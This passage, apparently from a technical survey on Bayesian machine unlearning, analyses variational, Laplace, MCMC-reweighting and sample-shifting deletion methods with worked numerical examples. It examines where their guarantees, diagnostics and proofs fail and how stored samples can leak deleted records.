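The fit fails because it is too wide along (1, 1). The exact full posterior has a precision of 2.10 in that direction, 2 of which came from the deleted record. The fit has a precision of only 1.11, so subtracting 2 makes it negative. Mean-field fits are usually criticized for being too narrow, and Margossian and Saul prove that they never overstate the variance of a single parameter when the exact posterior is normal. Here, the fitted variance of each weight is 0.90, while the exact variance is 4.4. But the theorem does not cover the sum of the two weights, which is what the deleted record measured.

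The EUBO has no minimum here, even if u is a mean-field normal distribution. The variances of u settle at 1/0.11, the same as mean-field retraining would give. Its mean starts at (1.43, 1.43) and moves towards the correct value, (0, 0), but the objective is ten times as steep there as at the start, so the optimiser continues past it without limit. Nguyen and colleagues' cubic regression also combined independent normal distributions with a cluster of erased points, and the same unlimited drift may explain why the divergence there reached 267 nats. Their adjusted likelihood would make the target valid, but its threshold λ would determine where the mean stops.

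Deleting the other record from the same fit does not cause this problem, because the eigenvalues are then 1.11 and 1.09. KL(q‖p) is 0.79 nats in both cases, so the operator cannot use it to predict which deletion will fail. Deletion can also fail at a smaller divergence. If a record has equal inputs and a leverage of 0.9, and the two weights have equal variances, a correlation of −0.12 between the weights is enough to make the target invalid, with KL(q‖p) at only 0.007 nats. As the leverage approaches 1, the divergence needed for failure approaches zero.

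An operator can at least detect the problem in advance. For a linear model with a normal fit, the division works only if the record's leverage, calculated with the fitted covariance, is below 1. The record at (1, 1) has an exact leverage of 0.95, but the fitted covariance gives 1.80, so the division fails. For a batch of records, the largest eigenvalue of the leverage matrix must be below 1.

### Unlearning from a Laplace approximation

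Rawat and colleagues compared variational unlearning with a counterpart based on the Laplace approximation. Both methods use only the fitted posterior and the erased data. The Laplace rule looks for the peak of the surrogate,

θ* = argmax [log q(θ) − log p(De|θ)]

and centres a normal distribution on it. The new precision is the fitted precision plus the second derivative of log p(De|θ) at θ*. That derivative is normally negative, so the rule subtracts the curvature that the erased data contributed.

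The search for a peak can diverge, just as the EUBO can, because the parameters can make the erased data arbitrarily improbable. Rawat and colleagues therefore multiply log q by a factor, λ_L, to keep the result near the original fit. In the regression with two weights, a Laplace approximation with a diagonal covariance is identical to the mean-field fit, so the objective has no peak unless λ_L exceeds 1.8, whereas Bayes' rule gives a factor of exactly 1.

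In the sine-wave network experiment, retraining without the 200 middle points shifted the predictions in the gap and widened the error bars. With a small λ_L, the Laplace rule also shifted the predictions slightly and increased the uncertainty in the gap, while a larger λ_L kept the model close to where it started. The Laplace rule moved the predictions less than the variational method but represented the uncertainty better. It was also highly sensitive to λ_L. Very small values of each method's parameter produced posteriors under which the deleted data were extremely improbable, whereas retraining leaves the model uncertain about the gap.

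The covariance can fail separately, because adding and subtracting curvatures can produce a matrix that is not a valid covariance. An appendix gives a one-parameter example, which shows that this can happen without independence assumptions. The prior is proportional to exp(−θ⁴ + 1.5θ²), and two observations contribute the factors exp(−(θ + 1)²) and exp(−(θ − 1)²). At the peak of the full posterior, θ = 0, the prior's curvature is −3 and each observation's is 2, so the Laplace approximation has a precision of 1. Removing either observation leaves a precision of −1, which is invalid. The exact posterior remains valid because the θ⁴ term makes its tails decay, but the approximation has discarded that term.

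Rawat and colleagues attribute these failures to dividing out a factor that was never in the starting distribution, which resembles deleting a record the model never saw. The result may be a function that cannot be normalised, or a proper distribution that is not the retrained posterior, which is harder to notice. Even when the target exists, they write, "there is no assurance on how close" it is to the retrained posterior, "in terms of KL or otherwise".

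### Errors that build up

Exact deletions give the same result whether they are done all at once or one at a time in any order. Montcho and colleagues derived their deletion rule from this property, which approximate deletions lack. Rawat and colleagues warn that repeated variational unlearning can propagate errors, since each result becomes the starting point for the next deletion.

The decomposition extends to a sequence of deletions. Let u_k be the result of deletion k, p̃_k its surrogate target and g_k = u_k/p̃_k the error that the optimiser left behind. After K deletions, all the likelihoods cancel and

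KL(u_K‖retrained) = E[log(q/p)] + E[log g₁] + … + E[log g_K] + constant

where every average is over the final distribution, u_K. At deletion k, however, the optimiser minimised the average of log g_k over u_k. An error that was negligible where u_k had its mass can matter a great deal where u_K ends up.

One hundred records at (0.1, 0.1), each with the label 0.3, together contribute exactly what the single record at (1, 1) did. If they replace that record, deleting all of them at once from the mean-field fit fails as before. But if the operator deletes them one at a time and fits a new mean-field distribution after each deletion, every target is valid and every optimisation succeeds.

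| Records deleted | Mean of each weight after repeated unlearning | Mean of each weight after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 50 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
| 90 | −0.58 | 1.00 |
| 100 | −6.43 | 0 |

After the first deletion, the mean is off by less than 0.001. After the hundredth, KL(unlearned‖retrained) is 4.1 nats, while ignoring every deletion request would give only 1.6. The variances match those of mean-field retraining throughout, so checking them would not reveal the error.

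Measured errors need not grow this way in every model. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) also warns that errors too small to matter in one round of unlearning a language model could add up over several. When its method removed 400 samples in five rounds of 80, the model's overlap with the deleted text stayed close to that of a retrained model in every round. Five rounds is a short sequence, though. In the regression example, the mean was still within 0.11 of the correct value after fifty deletions.

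### Richer families of distributions

The most direct remedy is to approximate the starting posterior more closely. A normal distribution with a full covariance matrix would solve the regression example exactly, and normalising flows made both variational methods work in the banknote experiment. The difficulty is that a full covariance matrix gets very large, with 211,575 distinct entries for the 650 weights in the Fashion-MNIST experiment and about 500 billion for a million weights.

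A better fit alone does not provide a guarantee. A sufficient condition is that log(q/p) lies between −c and c at every θ. Both uncontrolled terms are then at most c, so KL(u‖retrained) ≤ KL(u‖p̃) + 2c. This condition is demanding because two normal distributions with different covariances violate it for every c, unless the operator restricts the parameters to a bounded region.

Existing theory mostly bounds weaker quantities. For sparse Gaussian process regression, *Convergence of Sparse Variational Inference in Gaussian Processes Regression* (2020) shows that a sufficiently small KL divergence between the fit and the exact posterior bounds the errors in the mean and variance at any input. An unlearning theorem would have to show that such errors stay bounded after the fit is divided by the erased data's likelihood, which can magnify small errors.

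### Repairing an invalid covariance

Damping adds a constant to the diagonal of the curvature matrix. *Correlation-Guided Fast Machine Unlearning via Hessian Analysis* (2026) uses a small constant and states that this makes the matrix positive definite, which is true only if the constant exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue. In the regression example, that size is 0.89. A damping constant of 0.99 would give the correct precision of 0.10 along (1, 1), but the other direction would then have a precision of 2.10 instead of 0.12. Even with the correct mean, the result would be 0.96 nats from the retrained posterior.

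The same problem arises in expectation propagation, a fitting method that approximates the posterior by a product of factors, one for each part of the data. To update a factor, the method first removes it from the product, which can leave an invalid covariance. *Expectation propagation as a way of life* (2014) describes several repairs. One can skip the update and hope that later iterations fix the problem, replace each negative eigenvalue with a small positive number, or shift all the eigenvalues upwards. The paper advises against modifying a matrix with large negative eigenvalues.

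These repairs suit a fitting procedure that will later correct itself against the data, but in unlearning the repaired distribution is the final product. If the operator replaces −0.89 with 0.01, the variance along (1, 1) becomes 100, and with 0.001 it becomes 1,000. The true variance is 10, but the operator cannot determine that from the fit or the erased record. To justify a repair, the operator would have to prove how far the repaired distribution is from the retrained posterior, and positive definiteness does not prove that.

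### Removing what the fit actually contains

Gong and colleagues' method avoids the mismatch by subtracting the departing agent's stored factor instead of the true likelihood. If the two records in the regression belong to different agents, the stored factor for the record at (1, 1) has a precision of 1 for each weight and no off-diagonal entries. Subtracting it from 1.11 leaves 0.11, the same precision that mean-field retraining gives. The mean becomes (0.13, 0.13) instead of (0, 0), because the remaining agent fitted its factor while the deleted record still influenced the posterior. KL(unlearned‖retrained) falls from 1.6 nats to 0.006.

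This is by far the best result of any approximate remedy on the example, but a single calculation doesn't prove that the remedy works in general. A guarantee would need a bound on how much the remaining factors depend on the deleted one. It would also have to account for the number of factors, since deleting individual records requires a separate factor for each. In a simulated logistic regression with 1,280 observations, *Expectation propagation as a way of life* found that the method increasingly underestimated the variances as the number of parts rose from 2 to 64, although the means stayed accurate.

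In *Bayesian continual learning and forgetting in neural networks*, Bonnet, Cottart and colleagues (2025) remove part of the fitted likelihood without storing any factors. Their network learns from a stream of datasets and is meant to remember only the last N. To forget the oldest, it divides out the Nth root of its fitted likelihood, assuming that every dataset contributed equally. This keeps the precision positive and preserves the network's capacity to learn, which is the method's purpose. Bonnet and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may not hold in real scenarios, and for a deletion request that would be a serious flaw. In the regression example, the method would reduce each weight's precision to 0.605 whichever record the operator had to delete, while mean-field retraining gives 0.11 for one record and 1.10 for the other.

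### Keeping the retained data

An operator who keeps the retained data can correct each update instead of carrying forward the previous error. In the regression example, one Newton step using the retained record and the prior reaches the correct mean from any starting point. In ridge regression, the stored sums serve the same purpose. Quan and colleagues also note that a valid deletion can never reduce the posterior's uncertainty in any direction, which gives operators of linear models a simple check.

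*Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (Shang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) proves that Newton steps can control the build-up of errors in larger models. The paper studies regularised regression with about as many parameters as records, where the operator deletes records one at a time, up to a fixed share of the data. After each step, the operator calculates the gradient of the loss on the retained data. If the loss has curvature of at least μ and the gradient is no longer than μτ, the parameters are guaranteed to be within τ of the retrained ones. If the gradient is still too long after the allowed number of steps, the operator continues with gradient descent until the check succeeds.

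If the operator keeps the precise parameters between deletions, one Newton step per deletion is enough to certify each published model separately. If the operator keeps only the noisy published model, each deletion needs two. Certifying the whole sequence of releases takes one more step in each case. The theorem assumes strong convexity and excludes a small class of extreme datasets. It also concerns a point estimate with added Gaussian noise, not a posterior. For a Laplace approximation, the operator could recalculate the curvature at the corrected peak. The result would match a retrained Laplace approximation, but its distance from the exact retrained posterior would still need a bound.

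An operator can also use the retained data to bound the KL divergence for a single request. The evidence lower bound for u on the retained data equals log p(Dr) − KL(u‖retrained). Huggins and colleagues pair this bound with an upper bound on the evidence, called CUBO, to check ordinary variational fits. Applied to unlearning, the gap between the two bounds would be at least as large as KL(u‖retrained) and could be calculated without retraining. However, the operator has to estimate CUBO by sampling, and CUBO depends on the average square of a density ratio, which a few rare draws can dominate. If u is too narrow, the true CUBO may be infinite while every finite sample gives a finite estimate that suggests a good fit.

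## Reweighting MCMC samples

An operator can avoid the errors of a fitted formula by storing samples from the full posterior and reweighting them after a deletion. *Markov Chain Monte Carlo-Based Machine Unlearning* (Nguyen, Oikawa et al., 2022) introduces a method of this kind called MCU, which uses only the erased data when a request arrives.

### The algorithm

Most of the computation happens before anyone requests a deletion. The operator runs MCMC on the full data and keeps the resulting parameter values, called the candidate set. With each candidate θ the operator also stores

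h(θ) = log p(D|θ) + log p(θ)

which costs nothing extra, because the sampler computes it anyway when deciding whether to accept a move.

When a request arrives, the operator evaluates the likelihood of the erased data at every candidate and computes two numbers:

score(θ) = h(θ) − log p(De|θ)

weight(θ) ∝ 1/p(De|θ)

The deletion rule makes the score equal to the log-density of the retrained posterior plus a constant. The operator returns either the highest-scoring candidate, as an estimate of the most probable retrained parameters, or the weighted average of all the candidates. The weighted candidates together approximate the retrained posterior. This is importance sampling, in which samples from one distribution (the proposal) represent another (the target) after each is weighted by the ratio of the target density to the proposal density.

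### Five samples from the example with 100 records

In the example with 100 observations, the full posterior is N(0, 0.01) and the erased record is 5. Suppose the operator has stored only five candidates. The table gives log-densities and scores relative to their values at θ = 0. Its last column repeats the calculation for an erased record of 50.

| Candidate θ | Stored h(θ) | Score | Raw weight (thousands) | Normalised weight | Normalised weight, record of 50 |
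|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.13 | −0.845 | −0.187 | 1,299 | 0.350 | 0.981 |
| −0.05 | −0.125 | 0.126 | 865 | 0.233 | 0.018 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 673 | 0.181 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | −0.125 | −0.374 | 524 | 0.141 | 0.000 |
| 0.13 | −0.845 | −1.487 | 354 | 0.095 | 0.000 |

For the record with value 5, the best-scoring candidate is −0.05, almost exactly the retrained mean of −0.0505. The weighted average is −0.038. The candidate at −0.13 has the largest weight but not the highest score, because the weight only corrects for how often the sampler visits a region.

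A common summary of the weights is the effective sample size, which is one divided by the sum of the squared normalised weights. Here it is 4.2, so the five weighted candidates are equivalent to about four direct draws from the retrained posterior. For the record of value 50, it falls to 1.04. The weighted average is then −0.128 and cannot reach the retrained mean of −0.505, because an average of the candidates must lie within their range. The same limit prevents MCU from drifting without bound, which can happen with the EUBO.

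Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that, under fairly general conditions, the number of candidates required is about exp(KL(target‖proposal)), which for unlearning is exp(KL(retrained‖full)). This formula gives 1.1 for the record of value 5, so a handful of candidates is enough, and about 350,000 for the record of value 50. The theorem determines the number only up to the typical fluctuation of the log-ratio between the densities, so the second figure could be off by a factor of about 150 in either direction.

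### Flattening the posterior

If deletion moves the posterior a long way, the candidates lie in the wrong place and no weighting can repair that. Nguyen and colleagues therefore sample from a flattened posterior,

p̃(θ|D; α) ∝ [p(D|θ) p(θ)]^α, with α between 0 and 1,

and change the weight to exp((1 − α) h(θ))/p(De|θ), which also corrects for the flattening. For a normal posterior, the power α divides the variance by α. With α = 0.1, the standard deviation in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.32, and the retrained mean for the record of value 50 is 1.6 standard deviations from the centre instead of 5. The number of candidates required falls from about 350,000 to about 7.

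Flattening wastes candidates when the full and retrained posteriors are nearly the same, because it puts most of them where the retrained posterior has little mass. If the two posteriors were the same normal distribution, the formula of Chatterjee and Diaconis would give exp(d(α − 1 − log α)/2) candidates for d parameters. That is about 550 for nine parameters with α = 0.1. With α = 0.01, it is about 51,000 for six parameters and 4 × 10⁴¹ for 53.

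The operator also has to choose α before knowing what people will ask to delete. Nguyen and colleagues suggest setting aside some practice requests and picking the α whose results come closest to retraining. This can work if future requests resemble the practice ones, but it gives no assurance about an unusual request.

### Experiments on diabetes and phishing data

Nguyen and colleagues experiment only with logistic regression on problems of moderate dimension, where MCMC samples represent the posterior well. They compare their method with retraining and with Bayesian inference forgetting (BIF), which corrects the model with an influence function and requires the retained data.

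They first fitted a five-parameter curve to 50 synthetic points and deleted a cluster of 8, using 3,000 candidates. With α = 1, both MCU and BIF moved the predictions towards those of the retrained model but left a visible gap around the deleted cluster. With α = 0.1, MCU came closer to the retrained model than either method had with α = 1.

The Pima Indians diabetes dataset has 768 patients and eight medical measurements, which give a model with nine parameters. Nguyen and colleagues kept 178 patients for testing, trained on the other 590 and drew 10,000 candidates. They then tested 23 different deletions of 200 patients, each chosen because it changed the model. Each deletion removed about a third of the training data, which is a demanding test for a method that assumes small deletions. On the training data and the erased patients, MCU's accuracy was closer than BIF's to the retrained model's,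 especially with α = 0.1. On the test patients, MCU roughly matched the retrained model, while BIF fell well below it. MCU also ran much faster than BIF or retraining.

The phishing dataset has 100,000 web pages for training and 30,127 for testing. In each of 20 trials, Nguyen and colleagues picked a page, reversed the labels of its 200 nearest neighbours (including the page itself), and then tried to unlearn them with α = 0.01. MCU and BIF did about equally well using the 5 most important features. With all 52 features, BIF was better, although MCU still raised the accuracy above that of the corrupted model. The calculation for 53 parameters (52 weights and a bias) suggests that MCU did worse because, with that much flattening, one candidate probably carried nearly all the importance weight. MCU may still have improved the accuracy because 100,000 records determine the parameters so precisely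 that even a posterior ten times too wide contains good classifiers.

In a further test, unlearning the mislabelled pages improved accuracy, while unlearning random groups of 200 correctly labelled pages reduced it. MCU can therefore help an operator find out which source supplied bad data. Accuracy is a sensible measure for this use, which does not require the unlearned model to be indistinguishable from a retrained one. Matching a retrained model's accuracy is much weaker evidence that a person's record has been forgotten.

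### Consistency is not a bound

The weighted average converges to the retrained mean as the number of candidates grows without limit. This property, called consistency, holds under mild conditions. But an operator has a fixed number of candidates, and consistency does not bound the error at any fixed number.

Theorems for finite numbers of candidates are hard to use as guarantees. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove one for normalised weights, but remark that they did not try to make its error bounds tight. For the record of value 5 and 10,000 independent candidates, it allows the estimated probability of an event to be wrong by 0.95 or more up to 64 per cent of the time. The true error is normally below 0.01. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Importance Sampling*, prove another bound for bounded functions. It depends on the second moment of the weights, which is the average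 squared weight under the proposal when the weights are scaled to average 1. They note that their result is less useful for means and covariances.

For unlearning with α = 1, this second moment equals exp(D₂(retrained‖full)), where D₂ is the order-2 Rényi divergence. With many candidates, the effective sample size is roughly their number divided by the second moment. For the record of value 5, the moment is 1.29, so 10,000 candidates give an effective sample size of about 7,700. For the record of value 50, the moment is 1.6 × 10¹¹, far larger than the 350,000 candidates needed according to the KL formula, because a few extremely rare candidates contribute most of the average squared weight.

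The second moment can also be infinite, as it is for the earlier regression record with a leverage of 0.6. In *On the variability of case-deletion importance sampling weights*, Peruggia (1997) derived the conditions under which it is finite for a Bayesian linear model. In two real datasets, some records violated these conditions and the resulting estimates were highly unreliable.

Such records are not rare in small datasets. Epifani and colleagues examined 11 measurements of a chemical reaction and found that two of them each gave weights with infinite variance when deleted. They also randomly split data on 95 mammal species into five groups of 19, as in cross-validation. In 659 of 10,000 such splits, at least one group gave weights with infinite variance when deleted.

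The weighted average can still be useful when the second moment is infinite. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that the mean squared error is then infinite, but the average absolute error may still be moderate. In the example with leverage 0.6, KL(retrained‖full) is only 0.292 nats. Flattening helps here too, because it thickens the tails of the proposal. For a leverage of h, any α below 2(1 − h) makes the second moment finite.

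Logistic regression behaves better. Epifani and colleagues prove that with a normal prior every moment of the unflattened weights is finite, even if one deletes all the data. Their result covers the model Nguyen and colleagues used for the diabetes data. But finite moments can still be enormous, particularly with many parameters. *Importance sampling for Bayesian inference* (2026) notes that for a fixed dataset the computation needed can grow exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, which measures how informative the data are compared with the prior. The paper avoids this growth by averaging the error over datasets, but a deletion request concerns one fixed dataset.

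Estimating the probability of a rare event takes more candidates than estimating an average. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that estimating the probability of an event A to within a small percentage takes about exp(KL(target given A‖proposal)) candidates. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) gives a simpler necessary and sufficient condition for this result. The required number is at least one divided by the probability of A under the proposal. An operator who wants to check outputs with a probability of 0.00001 under the full posterior therefore needs at least 100,000 candidates, and (ε, δ)-unlearning is largely about outputs that rare.

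It is possible to prove a bound in one direction if the operator returns a random candidate instead of the best one or the average. Suppose the operator draws S independent candidates from the full posterior and releases one of them with probability equal to its normalised weight. Let w(θ) be the retrained density divided by the full density. Averaging over the other candidates and applying Jensen's inequality gives

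retrained density / unlearned density ≤ 1 + (w(θ) − 1)/S

and so KL(retrained‖unlearned) is at most the second moment minus one, divided by S. For the record of value 5 and 10,000 candidates, this is 0.00003 nats. But the operator would have to know the second moment, and actual MCMC samples are not independent. The bound also runs in the less important direction, since it does not limit evidence that the deleted record still has an influence.

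### What a diagnostic certifies

Montcho and colleagues point out that cross-validation, which tests a model on records left out of its training, requires the same division by a likelihood as unlearning. Statisticians have therefore spent decades looking for ways to tell from the weights alone whether to trust them.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the obvious check, stopping when the variance of the result estimated from the weights is small, is unsound. For any tolerance, there is a number of samples at which the check will very probably pass, whatever the two distributions are. If the samples have missed the region where the weights are large, the result is inaccurate, but its estimated variance is small because the large weights are missing from the calculation.

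The usual check in leave-one-out cross-validation looks at the shape of the tail instead. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. With 10,000 independent samples, it uses the top 300. The fitted shape parameter, k̂, estimates how many finite moments the weights have, since a tail of shape k has finite moments only up to order 1/k. The method then replaces the largest weights with the values the fitted distribution predicts, which reduces the variance but adds some bias.

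In linear regression with known noise variance, the true k is the leverage of the deleted record. In the published version of their paper, Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues (2024) give a rule of thumb that a reliable smoothed estimate needs about 10^(1/(1−k)) samples, which is 100 for a leverage of 0.5, about 2,200 for 0.7 and ten billion for 0.9. They recommend a warning when k̂ exceeds 0.7, or a lower threshold with fewer than about 2,000 samples.

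The diagnostic also detects problems that the theoretical variance does not reveal. In one test, Vehtari and colleagues used 10,000 draws from a heavy-tailed distribution to approximate a normal one, so the weights were bounded and had finite variance. By 128 dimensions, all but a few weights were practically zero. At 1,024 dimensions, the bound was about 2 × 10⁷⁷, far above any observed weight, and k̂ correctly indicated failure.

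Checking k̂ would be a valuable addition to MCU. The operator can compute it when a request arrives, without retraining or using the retained data, and reject the weighted samples if it is high. Variational unlearning has no check that is as easy to compute. The records that produce high values also tend to be the influential ones, whose deletion matters most.

A low value of k̂ is weaker evidence, because it describes only the candidates that the operator has. In the earlier example, the posterior has 99.9 per cent of its mass in region A and 0.1 per cent in region B, and deletion moves 91 per cent of the mass to B. If the operator stores 1,000 independent candidates, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is in B. If none is, and the erased data are equally likely everywhere in A, all the weights are equal. The effective sample size is then the full 1,000 and the tail shows nothing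 unusual, yet the weighted set misses about 91 per cent of the retrained posterior. Chatterjee and Diaconis construct a similar counterexample to a diagnostic of their own. Vehtari and colleagues acknowledge that such cases could make k̂ misleading too, but report that they have not met one in their applications except with very small samples.

Even an accurate k̂ describes only the error of an average for one dataset and one deletion request, so it cannot be converted into an ε and a δ.

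### What the stored samples disclose

The operator draws the candidates before any request, using the data that people will later ask to erase. Reweighting changes what the operator returns but leaves the candidate set unchanged, so anyone who obtains that set can recover information about the erased record.

The stored log-densities are the most revealing part. In the example with 100 records, let T be the sum of all the records. For any two candidates,

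h(θ₁) − h(θ₂) = −50(θ₁² − θ₂²) + T(θ₁ − θ₂)

so an outsider who reads two entries can solve for T and, knowing the retained records, recover the deleted value exactly, just as from a published posterior mean.

The operator can fix this part by replacing each h(θ) with its score, which depends only on the retained data and the prior. But the positions of the candidates still follow the full posterior, so the same outsider can recover the deleted value to within about 0.1 by averaging 10,000 independent candidates. To serve later requests, the operator also has to keep either the original log-densities or the accumulated weights, and each weight is inversely proportional to the likelihood of everything erased so far.

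Keeping the candidate set secret would avoid exposing the record in this way, but the guarantee would then depend on that secrecy. If the set leaked, an observer could recognise with certainty any unlearned model released as a single candidate, because a new sample from a continuous posterior would almost never match a stored one. The operator could instead destroy the set after each request, but would then have to draw a new one from the retained data before serving the next request.

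## Shifting MCMC samples and the one-way KL bound

Reweighting leaves the samples drawn from the full posterior in place. An operator can instead move them towards the retrained posterior. Fu, He and Tao (2022), in *Knowledge Removal in Sampling-Based Bayesian Inference*, subtract the same vector from every sample and prove a bound on KL(unlearned‖retrained). Their method grew out of *Bayesian Inference Forgetting* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the BIF method that Nguyen and colleagues compared with MCU.

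### One vector for every sample

Adding a vector s to every sample from the full posterior gives samples from the same distribution moved by s, whose density is p(θ − s|D). The aim is to find the s that minimises

KL(p(θ − s|D) ‖ p(θ|Dr))

Moving both distributions back by s does not change the divergence. By the deletion rule, it then equals a constant minus

E_full[log p(D, θ + s) − log p(De|θ + s)]

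where the average runs over the original samples. The best shift maximises this average.

To approximate the best shift, multiply the second term by a weight w. At w = 0 the operator deletes nothing and the best shift is zero. At w = 1 the deletion is complete. Differentiating the condition for a maximum shows that, as w leaves zero, the best shift moves at the rate −H⁻¹g, where

H = −E_full[∇² log p(D, θ)], g = E_full[∇ log p(De|θ)]

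H is the curvature of the negative log-posterior, averaged over the samples, and g is the average gradient of the erased data's log-likelihood. Fu and colleagues assume this rate holds all the way to w = 1. They call H⁻¹g the MCMC influence function and subtract it from every sample.

In the example with 100 observations, H is 100. The gradient for the record of value 5 is 5 − θ, which averages 5 under the full posterior. Each sample therefore moves by −0.05, while the retrained mean is −5/99, or −0.0505. The shifted samples follow N(−0.05, 0.01), which is 0.000038 nats from the retrained posterior. Ignoring the request would leave a gap of 0.126 nats. If the operator releases one draw, the smallest ε at δ = 0.00001 is about 0.06. The correction works well here for such a simple method, but this is a measurement on only one dataset.

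The method needs the retained data because H sums the curvature over all records. Using the curvature of only the 99 retained records would have given the exact shift here.

### What a shift cannot change

Shifting a distribution does not change its shape. The full posterior in the example has variance 1/100 and the retrained one has variance 1/99, so even the best shift leaves a KL divergence of 0.000025 nats. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a shift cannot recover the retrained posterior exactly.

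This mismatch grows as the operator deletes more records. In the table, the 100 observations always sum to zero, and every erased record has the value 1. All divergences are KL(unlearned‖retrained) in nats.

| Records deleted | Best shift | Computed shift | KL after best shift | KL after computed shift | KL if ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0101 | −0.0100 | 0.000025 | 0.000026 | 0.0051 |
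| 10 | −0.111 | −0.100 | 0.0027 | 0.0082 | 0.56 |
| 40 | −0.667 | −0.400 | 0.055 | 2.19 | 13.4 |

For forty deletions, the computed shift covers only 60 per cent of the distance, which accounts for most of the 2.19 nats. Deleting the records one at a time, with the curvature updated after each, would reduce that part of the error from 2.13 nats to 0.004, but the other 0.055 nats would remain. Even with the best shift, one draw needs an ε of about 5.6 at δ = 0.00001, because the retrained posterior is wider and sometimes produces values that the shifted one almost never does. The mismatch in width also adds up over parameters. If each of 100 parameters loses 40 per cent of its precision, the best shift leaves 5.5 nats.

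In some cases the method returns the original samples unchanged. In the earlier regression, the deleted record has a leverage of 0.6 but lies exactly on the fitted line, so its average gradient is zero and so is the computed shift. KL(unlearned‖retrained) stays at 0.158 nats and the smallest ε at 13.4. In a linear model with known noise, a shift can correct for a record's residual but not its leverage.

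If deleting data moves probability from one peak of the posterior to another, a shift cannot reproduce that change either, because it moves all the peaks together.

### The theorem

Fu and colleagues state their guarantee as ε-knowledge removal, the limit of ε on KL(unlearned‖retrained). Here "retrained" means the distribution that the same inference method would produce from the retained data. To prove a bound they make four assumptions, all about the log-prior and the log-likelihood of each record, averaged over the full posterior and treated as functions of the shift:

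1. Their slopes are bounded.
2. Near a shift of zero, their gradients and curvatures change at a bounded rate.
3. Near zero, the negative of each is strongly convex, with curvature of at least some μ > 0 in every direction.
4. For every weight w between 0 and 1, a best shift exists in that same neighbourhood.

With n records in total and |De| erased, a first theorem states that the computed shift differs from the best one by at most a constant times |De|²/n². The second gives the guarantee. Under the four assumptions, the algorithm performs ε-knowledge removal with

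ε = KL(p(θ − s*|D) ‖ p(θ|Dr)) + O(|De|⁴/n³)

where s* is a local minimiser of the divergence over all shifts. The first term is what the best shift leaves behind, and the second is the cost of approximating that shift.

The example supports the second term. For 1, 10 and 40 deletions, |De|⁴/n³ is 0.000001, 0.01 and 2.56, while the actual error from the approximation was 0.0000005, 0.0056 and 2.13 nats.

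A third theorem bounds the unlearned model's expected loss on new data by its loss on the training data plus a penalty. Unlearning raises the penalty by at most a constant times √|De|/n. But the training data in this bound still include the erased records, on which unlearning is supposed to raise the loss, so the small change in the penalty does not show that the whole bound stays small.

### Can an operator use the guarantee?

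The theorem assumes that MCMC samples come from the exact posterior. The samplers in the experiments approximate it by taking noisy gradient steps on small batches of data. If such a sampler produced a variance of 1/80 instead of 1/100 in the example, the shifted samples would be 0.012 nats from the exact retrained posterior, more than 300 times as far as before. A sampler run on the retained data might have a similar bias, which would make the divergence in the definition smaller, but the theorem does not cover this case.

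For neural networks, the method is implausible if the samples come from the exact posterior, as the theorem assumes. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, together with their weights, does not change the network's predictions. With the usual priors, the exact posterior therefore has a copy of every peak for each ordering of the units, and an average over it treats all units in a layer alike. The vector H⁻¹g would then change the incoming weights of every unit in the layer by the same amount, whatever each unit had learned. Real samplers tend to stay near one peak, which makes the shift more sensible, but their samples then do not come from the distribution in the theorem.

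The convexity assumption is stricter than it looks because it must hold for every possible record. One record in a linear regression gives information about a single direction in parameter space, so its log-likelihood has no curvature in any other direction. The assumption therefore fails for any linear regression with two or more parameters, and for logistic regression. The proof seems to need only that the total log-likelihood of the retained records has enough curvature, which is far more reasonable for a regression. Nobody has shown that even this weaker condition holds for a neural network.

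Even if all four assumptions hold, the operator cannot calculate ε, because its first term is a divergence from the retrained posterior. In a linear model with known noise, the operator can compute this term from the leverages of the erased records, but exact deletion is just as easy in that model. The theorem guarantees that the algorithm comes close to the best shift, but it does not establish how good the best shift is.

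The second term has an unstated constant. In the example, the constant is about half the square of the erased value, so it is about 0.5 for a record of value 1 and about 1,260 for one of value 50. In general it depends on the slopes, μ and how fast the curvature changes. The proof also sums one error term per parameter and treats the number of parameters as fixed, so the constant could be very large for a network. Even with a constant of 1, the term reaches 1 nat once the operator deletes n^(3/4) records, which is about 3,300 out of 50,000.

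Deleting data in small batches makes the term tiny for each batch, but the theorem applies only to the first batch, because every later one starts from shifted samples instead of the exact posterior that the proof requires.

The bound also covers only KL(unlearned‖retrained), for one dataset and one request, which is too weak for a privacy guarantee. For forty deletions with the best shift, KL(retrained‖unlearned) is 0.078 nats, but the Rényi divergence in that direction is infinite from order 2.5 upwards.

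The method also adds no randomness, so anyone who sees a single sample before and after the deletion can subtract one value from the other. In the example, the difference is −0.05, and multiplying it by −100 gives the deleted value, 5.

### The proofs of 2021

*Bayesian Inference Forgetting* contains the same shift and a different theorem about it. That theorem assumes that both posteriors are normal, with precisions nJ(θ₁) and (n − 1)J(θ₂). Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two posterior means and J is the Fisher information, the average curvature that one record contributes. Writing θ₁′ for the shifted mean, it claims ε-knowledge removal with an ε of order

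(n − 1)(θ₁′ − θ₂)ᵀJ(θ₂)(θ₁′ − θ₂) + tr(J(θ₁)⁻¹(J(θ₂) − J(θ₁))) + log(|J(θ₁)|/|J(θ₂)|)

An operator would need the retrained mean, θ₂, to evaluate this bound. The proof also contains an error. Suppose the erased record in the example has the value 0, equal to the average. The computed shift is correctly zero, and J is 1 for both posteriors, so all three terms of the bound are zero. But the variances are still 1/100 and 1/99, so the divergence is 0.000025 nats.

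The mistake is in the logarithm of a ratio of determinants. The factor (n/(n − 1))^d, where d is the number of parameters, should give a separate term, d·log(n/(n − 1)). The proof instead multiplies the other logarithm by this factor, so the final expression omits the difference in variance from having one record fewer. The omitted amount is small, roughly d/(4n²) nats for one deletion, but it is the part of the divergence that no shift can remove. The 2022 theorem corrects this by including the divergence that remains after the best shift.

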